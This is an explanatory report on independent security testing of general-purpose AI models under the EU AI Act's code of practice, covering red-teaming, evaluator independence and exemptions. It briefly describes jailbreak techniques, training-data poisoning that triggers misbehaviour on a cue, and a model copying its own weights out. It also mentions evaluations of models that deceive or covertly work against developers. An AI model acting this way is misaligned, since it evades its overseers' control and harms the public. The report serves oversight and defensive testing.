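# Independent testing and audits of the security of general-purpose AI models

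## What is tested, and the kinds of outside checks

Independent testing of a general-purpose AI model means that people outside the company that developed it examine the model or the company and report what they find. On security, they try to find out whether users can get the model to help with things it should refuse, whether the model can break into other people's computer systems, and whether someone could steal or sabotage the model. Government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial security firms all do this work. In the European Union, a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out when developers of the most capable models should bring in outsiders.

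### Models, weights and providers

Under the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can draft letters, translate and write software.

Models differ mainly in their weights, long lists of numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve the model's output. The weights are ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. Public authorities and individuals can also be providers, whether or not they charge for the model, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the rules.

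The Act puts extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models among the most capable, whose failures or misuse could cause harm at scale. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text current to 27 July 2026), a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach this threshold after about twelve days at full speed. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold in July 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

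Compute is only a stand-in for capability, so the law allows exceptions to the threshold. A provider above it can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or change the threshold itself. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter urged it to consider changing the threshold, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

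### Three things to secure

**Safeguards** stop users from misusing the model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a message that poses as a bank and tricks an elderly customer into revealing her password. The provider has trained the model to refuse. It may also run a second program that blocks harmful requests and answers, and it may close the accounts of people who keep trying. A tester plays the fraudster and tries to get past these defenses by rewording the request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or claiming to be preparing a training course for bank staff. An input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

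**Dangerous capabilities** are what a model could do to harm other people if it had no safeguards. In security, this mainly means cyberattacks. A web shop's programmer can ask a model to find the flaw that lets customers change prices at checkout so that he can fix it, but a thief can ask for the same flaw to exploit it. Testers measure how much of the thief's work the model can do, from finding the flaw to writing a program that exploits it and getting from the checkout page into the customer database. Safeguards make this harder to measure, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

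**Protection of the model** concerns theft and sabotage. For example, an intruder can take over an employee's account by sending her a malicious attachment disguised as an invoice, then copy the model's weights. The thief can then run the model on his own machines and retrain it until it no longer refuses anything, and the provider cannot switch it off. A saboteur might instead add doctored examples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves on a particular cue. Tests of this protection mostly examine the company's logins, networks, buildings and staff.

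A model's capabilities, its safeguards and the protection of its weights are interdependent. Safeguards are worthless if the weights are stolen, and the importance of both safeguards and weight protection depends on what the model can do. But a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others. For example, a model that resists every attempt to make it write a fraudulent message may still be stored on a poorly secured server.

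"Security-relevant function" is a convenient description for all three. It is not a defined term in the Code, which has its own vocabulary:

- Cyberattack capability comes under *model evaluations*. "Cyber offence" is one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.
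- Safeguards are *safety mitigations*, and signatories must make them robust enough to withstand attack. They come under model evaluations as well, because the evaluations have to cover how well the safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and against attackers who retrain the model.
- Protection from theft and unauthorised access comes under *security mitigations*, with its own list of measures, such as encryption of the weights and background checks on staff.

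Researchers who jailbreak chatbots would probably say they work in security, but under the Code they test safety mitigations. The risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company involves both safety and security. The Code's glossary lists this among "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees, so a test of what the model can do is also relevant to how well the company must guard it.

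### Six kinds of check

People use the names of these checks loosely. The Code's glossary defines model evaluation as little more than "a systemic risk assessment technique" and has no entries for red-teaming, penetration test, bug bounty or audit. The table gives the usual meanings of these terms in AI testing and computer security.

| Check | What it examines | What counts as a finding | What a clean result means |
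|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What a model can do, tends to do, or does under pressure, in a structured test | A measured result, such as the share of break-in tasks that the model completes | The model fell short on these tasks, with these tools and this much effort from the testers |
| Red-teaming | Whether people playing the attacker can reach a goal | A route that worked, with the steps to repeat it | This team found no route in the time it had |
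| Penetration test | An agreed list of computer systems | A weakness through which the tester got in, or could have | The testers found no way in through those systems at that date |
| Bug bounty | Whatever the provider opens to the public for a reward | A flaw that a stranger reports and the provider confirms | Nobody has reported a flaw, perhaps because few people looked |
| Security review | How well the provider's protection works as a whole | A gap that the expected attackers could use | The reviewers judge the protection adequate against those attackers |
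| Audit | The provider's conduct and records, against stated criteria | A criterion that the provider did not meet | The provider met the criteria, which may be weak |

A single mishap shows how far the checks differ. Say that an engineer left a spare copy of the weights on a server that everybody has since forgotten. An evaluation of the model will never bring it to light. A penetration tester whose contract covers the login service will walk past it, and a bounty hunter can find it only if the server faces the internet. A red team with the goal "get the weights" might well come across it, since it can take any route that the rules allow, including a phone call to the help desk. A security reviewer will find it if she compares the company's list of copies with what is actually on the disks. An auditor will find it if the criteria call for such a list and he samples the machines to see whether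 the list is complete. (The Code does in fact call for one: a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds the weights.)

The Code uses the terms "red-teaming" and "bug bounties" for tests of both the model and the provider's own systems. It lists red-teaming as a method of model evaluation, alongside question sets, benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps a human novice. It also lists red-teaming as a security mitigation, where the targets are the provider's network and premises. Bug bounties are likewise used to monitor a model after release and to test the provider's public-facing systems. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it "did red-teaming" unless the company adds what the red team attacked.

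Security reviews and audits are also easy to confuse, but they apply different standards. When examining a company's encryption, for example, a reviewer assesses whether it would stop a capable criminal group, while an auditor checks whether the company encrypted what its policy required and has records to prove it. A company with a weak policy and good records can therefore pass the audit but fail the review.

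In all six, finding a flaw is stronger evidence than finding none. One working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail. Failing to find one supports a weaker claim, and for some tests simple statistics show how much weaker. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts of the same kind and all of them fail, she can be 95% confident that the true success rate *p* is below the value that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred failures in a row therefore put the rate below about 1%. That is reassuring if such requests are rare, but much less so for a service that receives a million of them, since a rate just under 1% would let through nearly ten thousand. The calculation also covers only attempts like those she made. A real attacker looks for kinds she did not think of, and no formula can estimate how often those would succeed.

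The quality of the test matters just as much. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, gathers practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all of which the Code requires of model evaluations. A result is internally valid if it is right for the test setting, externally valid if it holds outside that setting, and reproducible if other people can repeat the test and get the same answer. A low score on break-in tasks may lack internal validity because a software bug stopped the model halfway, or external validity because the practice network looked nothing like a real one.

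### Who checks, and why outsiders

In a first-party check, the provider examines itself. In a second-party check, someone with a stake in the dealings, typically a customer, examines the provider. For example, a bank that wants to build a model into its help desk may send its own security staff to examine the supplier. In a third-party check, the examiner belongs to neither side. Some writers count firms that the provider hires and pays as second parties, while others count them as third parties if they reach their own conclusions. The Code uses the term "independent external", which rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the provider.

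Much of the case for third-party testing rests on conflicts of interest. An employee who finds a serious flaw works for the company that will have to delay a release because of it, and under the Code that company also decides how much risk is acceptable. In 2025, CSET cited assessments in which hardly any leading AI company had defined its acceptable level of risk. It also cited a report that fewer than half of the firms reviewed had described substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. This is decent evidence that companies' own checks had left gaps, but it doesn't show that outsiders would have filled them, and the companies may have changed their practices since.

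Outsiders also bring methods and knowledge that the provider lacks. The team that built a filter tends to test it against the attacks it had in mind while building, which are the ones the filter is most likely to stop. Somebody who has spent ten years breaking into hospital networks would start with different attacks. This argument holds even if the provider is unbiased, and for red-teaming it is probably stronger than the argument about bias, because the results depend heavily on what the attackers think of trying.

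Independent testing also helps regulators, customers and rival governments, who have little reason to take a provider's word and can give more weight to a finding from a body that gains nothing by it. But independence alone is not enough, because without a stated method they have to trust the tester instead of the provider. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the rules have to specify evaluations clearly enough for a tester in one country to produce results that a regulator in another can interpret.

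Outside testing also creates a security risk, because it gives more people sensitive access. To measure a dangerous capability properly, testers may need a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. An intruder who steals a tester's password can then use that version too, and the testing organisation may be much easier to break into than the provider. The testing organisation's reports are also valuable to a thief, who can use a list of working jailbreaks or unguarded servers until the provider has fixed them. Signatories of the Code must weigh the risk of deeper access and protect the evaluations accordingly, and outside evaluators must have adequate information security to qualify.

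This risk varies with the type of check. Someone who tries to jailbreak the public version of a chatbot gets no more access than a paying customer, so the test adds little risk. A reviewer of the provider's defences learns where the weights are and what guards them, which is about the most useful information a thief could have. The Code similarly makes outside evaluation of the model the default, and outside review of the provider's security an exception for cases where internal expertise is inadequate.

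## What the EU code of practice requires

Article 55(1) of the AI Act places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attacks on the model to find its weaknesses), assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU, track and report serious incidents, and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the duties have applied since August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, though models already on the market when the duties began have a transition period.

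None of the four duties mentions outsiders. Recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, allows for either internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, goes further. In the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, it describes outside evaluators as a key element of assessing systemic risks and bases this on Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and reduce those risks. If that is right, even a company that ignores the Code has some duty to involve outsiders. But this is a single sentence in a workshop notice, and a court could well read the article differently. The detailed rules on outsiders are all in the Code.

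### A voluntary code and its signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the page that hosts the official text, the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance another way.

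*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory followed the whole Code but did not meet Article 55. UGGC Avocats overstated the Code's effect when it wrote that signatories should benefit from a "presumption of compliance". Article 55(2) attaches a presumption of that kind to harmonised European standards, and lets providers rely on codes of practice until such a standard exists.

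About 26 companies signed early, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case the Safety and Security chapter doesn't apply to them. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only this chapter. It has made the same commitments on outside testing as OpenAI, but it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

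Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and in September 2026 it was still missing from the list of signatories, as were Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The Act still binds these companies if they place models with systemic risk on the EU market, but they have to demonstrate compliance by other means. UGGC Avocats reported that the Commission had announced stricter controls for them. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the Code also informs the Commission's assessment of whatever alternative a non-signatory proposes. If Meta used no outside evaluators, it would presumably have to explain why its own evaluations were just as reliable.

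### Outside evaluation by default

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full assessment of the model's systemic risks. The assessment must cover the four risks that the Code specifies, including cyber offence, and any others that the signatory identifies. Appendix 3 sets the rules for the model evaluations in this assessment. Appendix 3.5 requires the signatory to ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators evaluate the model, in addition to conducting its own evaluations.

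This duty applies to each risk separately, so several evaluators may have to look at the same model. A firm that specialises in cyberattacks may be a good choice for evaluating cyber offence, but the provider would need someone who knows biology to evaluate the risk from biological weapons.

The main deadline for the full assessment is the model's release. During training, providers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose themselves. Appendix 3 doesn't apply to these evaluations, so providers can run them without outside evaluators. A company could also use a new model internally for months before any outsider evaluates it. After release, the provider must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training has made the model more capable. For its most capable models,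 it must also update the assessment at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. It can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate, so an update doesn't necessarily require new outside testing.

The code exempts providers from outside evaluation if their model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they looked for an evaluator and couldn't find one.

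#### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a safe reference model. The reference model must meet these conditions:

- It went on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report (the document in which the provider explains how it assessed and reduced the risks).
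- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. It also assumes it for other companies' models if the provider has everything it would need to assess them in full, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The provider then has to show three things about the new model, again for each risk separately. First, the provider must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the models must have no known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably make the new one materially riskier.

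The exemption avoids a lot of duplicated work. If a provider releases a cheaper version of a model with the same safeguards and slightly lower scores, outsiders would probably learn little by testing it again.

The comparison with a reference model has weaknesses, because the provider runs the benchmarks and draws the comparison itself, and because equal scores can hide differences between the models if the benchmark is too easy. If both models solve 97 out of 100 break-in tasks, the new one might still be far better at harder tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Appendix 2 partly deals with this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement error and missing information. The provider must also justify the comparison in its Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge it.

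Another gap is that a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an outside evaluation, yet a provider could in principle still use it to exempt a new model. This gap should shrink over time, since few new models will score as low as the old ones.

The comparison is between individual versions of models. If a provider sells a version with fewer safeguards to vetted security firms, for example, it can't rely on the public version's status to exempt that one, because having fewer safeguards could increase the risk. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk have covered such trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases, so these versions may most need separate assessment.

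A reference model can also lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it is more dangerous than the provider thought. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped, including the outside evaluation.

#### No qualified evaluator found

A provider can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone adequately qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help.

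The provider then has to count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can complete half of a set of break-in tasks, and its own testers get the model to complete 45%. If experienced outsiders had also reached about 45%, the company might reasonably accept the five-point gap. Without an outside test, it should allow for the chance that a more skilled tester would have reached 55%, and add the safeguards or postpone the release. The Code has no formula for this, so the provider decides how much weight to give the uncertainty.

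A lot depends on what counts as a genuine search for evaluators. Appendix 3.5 doesn't address fees or contract terms, and a company that offered very little money would probably attract nobody. The AI Office could object, because the Code's recitals call for signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A large provider would also find it hard to argue that no evaluators exist. The European Commission selected 20 organisations for its July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications, partly for their demonstrated experience in evaluating general-purpose AI models. Some may be too busy, too specialised or too close to a particular provider, but it would be surprising if none were suitable.

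Whichever exemption a provider uses, it must explain in the Model Report why the conditions were met.

#### Tests of safeguards under attack

Appendix 3.3 requires model evaluations to test safeguards under attack. Evaluators must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective in future.

How thorough these tests must be depends on how much the provider relies on the safeguards. If a model cannot help a hacker even when performing at its best, its filters hardly affect the risk, and a light test is enough. Filters need intensive testing when they are all that prevents a model from planning a whole attack, because the case for releasing the model then depends on them.

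The Code doesn't divide the evaluations between a provider's own staff and outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to conduct evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which most naturally includes the tests in Appendix 3.3. A possible but weak alternative reading is that the evaluations need only cover the safeguards collectively, so a provider could give outside evaluators only the capability tests and attack the filters itself. A provider that relies mainly on its filters would then be excluding outside evaluators from the tests that matter most.

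After release, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are also exempt from this requirement. But there is no exemption for a provider that looked for evaluators before release and found none, so it must still give evaluators access afterwards.

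### Outside security review if expertise is inadequate

The rules differ for protecting the weights, where Appendix 4.5 lists ways for a provider to make sure that its protection can stop the attackers named in its Security Goal. One, in point (1), is to have the protection validated through regular independent external security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate".

Read literally, this means that a well-staffed provider needs no outside review, though that may not be the intended meaning. Google and Microsoft, for example, have large and respected security teams, and either could easily claim that its expertise is adequate.

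*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a legal analysis of a different part of the Code, uses the standard method for answering such questions. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then turns to the surrounding provisions and related law, and then to the provision's purpose. It also considers general principles of EU law such as proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have some practical effect.

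The ordinary meaning favours the well-staffed provider. The duty depends on a condition, and if the condition is false, there is no duty.

The surrounding provisions support the same reading. Appendix 3.5 makes outside evaluation the default by requiring it "unless" an exemption applies, and the drafters could have worded the provision on security reviews the same way. The condition about expertise appears only in point (1) of Appendix 4.5, so a provider with skilled staff is still subject to the other points, which call for frequent red-teaming, bug bounties and integrity tests of staff. A provider that used no outside model evaluators also has to justify this in its Model Report, whereas a provider that had no outside security review only has to attach any reports that exist.

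Whether expertise is adequate depends on the rule's purpose, which is to check whether the defences would stop particular attackers. Many security departments are good at building and running defences but have few people who have broken into a well-guarded company themselves. A provider might therefore have hundreds of security staff and still lack the expertise to do this check.

Insider threats are a harder problem. The Security Goal must cover them, and the Code's definition includes senior management. A security team that reports to the chief executive is badly placed to test whether the chief executive could steal the model's weights. The team may be skilled, but it lacks independence, and the condition in Appendix 4.5 covers only expertise. It would take a rather generous reading to extend that condition to independence.

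*Effet utile* doesn't support a general duty to get an outside security review either, because the clause, read literally, still has a practical effect on smaller companies with limited security staff. The literal reading, under which a provider with adequate expertise doesn't need an outside review, seems correct. The rule's purpose raises the standard for "adequate" but doesn't remove the condition.

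The provider initially judges whether it has enough expertise. It has to keep track of the key decisions in its risk management and give the AI Office evidence of them on request, so claiming expertise without support would be risky. A provider that lacks the expertise has to involve outsiders, even if it replaces the listed security measure with another. The Code generally allows such replacements if they achieve the same objective, but the objective here is external validation.

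Even the best-staffed provider must run bug bounties where appropriate and have a secure channel through which third parties can report problems. These are much narrower than a review, because people who report problems this way can't check, for example, who has access to the server room.

#### Is the difference justified?

One argument for treating security reviews differently is that providers already have a strong reason to protect their weights, because they lose a large investment in training if a model is stolen. But if users misuse the model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners bear most of the loss. Outside checks are most useful where the provider's interests differ from the public's, which suggests that they matter more for model evaluation than for security reviews.

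Computer security is also an older field than AI evaluation. Companies have tested their own networks for decades, so a competent internal team can draw on established methods. People who evaluate models are still working out how to draw out everything a model can do, and two skilled teams can get quite different results from the same model. A second opinion is therefore probably worth more in model evaluation than in security. An outside security review also brings a risk of leaks.

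However, the provider's interest in preventing theft is limited. If its model were stolen, it would lose some revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, but other people would bear the harm if the thief stripped out the safeguards and used the model for cyberattacks. The provider therefore has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. The risk of leaks isn't a decisive objection either, since the Code allows a similar risk when outside evaluators use versions of the model with few safeguards.

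The strongest objection, in my view, would be about the condition rather than the difference as such.

A team that lacks expertise may not know what it is missing, so the companies that most need an outside review are also the most likely to decide wrongly that they don't need one. Appendix 3.5 avoids this problem by not letting a provider skip outside model evaluation just because it is confident in its own staff.

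### Models weaker than an open one

Commitment 6, which includes the duty to protect models from theft and unauthorised access, doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief has little reason to steal a model if he can get a better one for free. Appendix 4.5 implements Commitment 6, so its provisions on outside security review don't apply to such a model either.

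The wording doesn't make clear whether a model counts as "inferior" if it is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task. For example, a model might write worse essays than the open model but find more software flaws, so a thief who wanted to break into hospital computer systems would still prefer to steal it. Given the Code's purpose, a provider should probably claim the exemption only if its model is weaker in every capability that matters for systemic risk.

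The reasoning is also stronger for theft than for sabotage. If an intruder tampers with the training of a weak model that millions of people use, a stronger open model doesn't help those people. Article 55 contains no exemption for weak models, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider that left such a model unprotected would be taking a legal risk.

Some providers want "marginal risk" clauses, which let them accept a risk because their model adds little to the danger that other models already pose. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office took the position that such clauses may apply only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade-press article. Commitment 6 exempts weak models for much the same reason, but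 only from the security rules.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider with a strong security team has three models, all with systemic risk: a flagship, a smaller version of it, and a budget model that is weaker than an open model in every relevant capability.

The flagship scores higher than any model the provider could use as a reference. Outside evaluators must therefore assess it for every systemic risk before release, unless the provider searches early and finds no qualified evaluator.

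The smaller version has the same safeguards as the flagship and scores below it on everything except cyberattacks, where its extra training in programming helped. The provider can therefore treat it as similarly safe for the other risks but needs outside evaluators for cyber offence. The flagship can't serve as a reference model until the AI Office has received its Model Report, which in some cases may arrive up to 15 business days late. If both models launch on the same day and the report is late, the smaller version doesn't qualify for the exemption at launch.

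The budget model is exempt from Commitment 6, but that exemption does not affect the requirements for model evaluation. The developer can skip outside evaluation of the budget model only if it is similarly safe to the flagship, which is likely if its safeguards are as good as the flagship's.

| Model | Outside evaluation before release | Access for outside evaluators after release | Outside security review |
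|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | For every systemic risk, unless the search fails | For every systemic risk | Not while internal expertise is adequate |
| Smaller version | For cyber offence only, unless the search fails | For cyber offence only | Not while internal expertise is adequate |
| Budget model | None, if similarly safe for every risk | None, if similarly safe for every risk | None |

The result for the budget model would change if it were the company's only product, because the company would then need another developer's model as a reference. The open model might qualify, but only if it was on the market before July 2025 or had been through the full assessment, and if the company knew enough about how it was made. The downloaded weights alone wouldn't tell the company enough. A start-up in this position would probably need outside evaluators for a model that the Code doesn't require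 it to protect from theft.

### How the duty changed during drafting

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The first draft, of November 2024, already called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, and listed the AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible testers.

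The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The drafters removed the key performance indicators, which were measures of whether a provider had met a commitment, and instead made the commitments on reporting more precise. They also warned stakeholders not to expect the indicators back in the final version.

The final version of the chapter has ten commitments. The law firm Freshfields describes the change from the third draft as significant streamlining. The final text is in some ways more specific about outside testing than the first draft, which called for "sufficient" testing. Outside testing is now the default for each systemic risk, with two exemptions that providers must justify using. The provision no longer names the AI Office as an example of a tester, and the AI Office receives the outside evaluators'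 available reports through the Model Report.

The final text still has few specific numbers. It sets no minimum number of evaluators, and even the 20-day public call is only an example. Much therefore depends on how the AI Office interprets terms such as "adequately qualified". The Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

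## Who does the testing and how independence is judged

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, puts the number of evaluation organisations at a few dozen worldwide, so AI providers have few to choose from. They include government institutes, non-profits and businesses. Nearly all need the providers' cooperation to do their work, which makes it hard to say when one counts as independent.

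### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a publicly funded part of the British government. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well their safeguards withstand attack. In its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. AISI believes state-backed evaluators can make a special contribution in national security. For instance, evaluators can better test whether a model could help attack a power grid if they know how hostile states carry out such attacks, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret.

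AISI can't force a company to hand over an unreleased model, and neither can its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the government's standards agency, NIST. Both work by agreement with the providers, although neither needs permission to test a model that anyone can download. AISI and other government institutes have also agreed on guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities.

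The EU AI Act's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, to conduct its own evaluation of a model if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission has appointed 60 experts to this panel for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The Commission can ask panel members or other independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that the AI Office also sought contractors in July 2025 to strengthen its enforcement on systemic risks.

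### Non-profits

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own, and looks for behaviour that its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or secretly work against them. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2026 it examined OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release.

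ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives a good picture of how evaluators divide up the work. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for evaluators to work inside the company:

- METR will run two assessments, of alignment (whether a model does what it should) and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
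- Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These assignments are relevant mostly to the Code's loss-of-control risk. None of them tests how well a model can attack computer systems or help make a weapon, so OpenAI would still need other evaluators for cyber offence and biological weapons.

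None of these groups has legal power over a provider, and their funding is precarious. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a few small groups, mostly non-profits, that the largest AI companies now want to rely on, but nobody has settled who will pay for the extra work.

### Commercial testers and security auditors

Irregular is a security company that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Gray Swan specialises in attacks on safeguards and runs competitions in which members of the public win prizes for jailbreaks. Both sell their services to providers, so they have commercial reasons to keep their customers happy.

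Conventional security auditors, mostly accountancy and cybersecurity firms, examine the provider rather than the model. They check a company's logins, networks and records against general standards such as ISO 27001. They know how to check who can enter a server room, but most have little experience of testing AI models. However, the division between these auditors and model testers has started to become less clear. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, to place evaluators inside the company.

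| Type | Examples | Main subject | Who pays | Legal power over providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes | AISI, CAISI | Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities; safeguards | Taxpayers | None to demand an unreleased model |
| EU regulator | AI Office | Compliance with the AI Act; systemic risks | Taxpayers | Can evaluate models under Article 92 |
| Non-profits | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | Autonomy, deception, biology | Mostly donors, sometimes with help in kind from providers | None |
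| Commercial testers | Irregular, Gray Swan | Cyberattacks, jailbreaks | Mostly providers | None |
| Security auditors | Accountancy and cybersecurity firms | The provider's own systems and records | The provider | None |

### What "independent external" means

The glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the Code's chapter, defines an "independent external" person or body by two conditions. The person or body must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or managerially, and the same goes for the signatory's subsidiaries and associates. They must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions or making recommendations, and the definition includes contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies as part of this.

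The Code doesn't explain the three kinds of dependence, but their ordinary meaning is fairly clear. An evaluator depends on a provider financially if it couldn't easily do without the provider's money, operationally if it needs the provider's staff or equipment to function, and managerially if the provider can appoint its directors or tell them what to do. Because the definition includes subsidiaries and associates, a provider can't get around it by paying the evaluator through a related company it controls.

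A wealthy consulting firm that doesn't depend on a provider at all would meet the first condition, but it would fail the second if its contract let the provider rewrite its conclusions. The second condition covers only conclusions and recommendations, not publication, so an evaluator that is free to reach its own conclusions but barred from publishing them may still count as independent under the Code.

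### Qualifications

An independent evaluator must also be qualified. Appendix 3.5 has three requirements:

- It must have significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It must have appropriate information-security protocols, both internal and external.
- It must have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

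Appendix 3.4 gives three examples of suitable expertise for any evaluation team, internal or external: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having designed an evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; and three years' work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new. These examples are only indicative, and any one of them may be enough. A hacker without a degree could qualify after three years of breaking into corporate networks, if someone else on the team knew how to evaluate models.

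The security requirement is vaguer, because the Code names no standard for evaluators to meet. If the AI Office expects eight researchers to secure their systems as well as a large company does, few non-profits will qualify.

The confidentiality requirement protects the provider, which could misuse it by calling every embarrassing result a trade secret. But the requirement covers only *commercially* confidential information. That might include how a provider filtered its training data, but it shouldn't include the fact that its model helped a tester break into a hospital network.

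These requirements apply only to people who evaluate models. An outside security reviewer under Appendix 4.5 must be independent, since the definition applies throughout the chapter, but the Code lists no qualifications for reviewers.

### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The provider first decides whether its evaluator is independent and qualified, but the AI Office may later disagree. To clarify its expectations, the Office presented its proposed scoring system at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October 2026.

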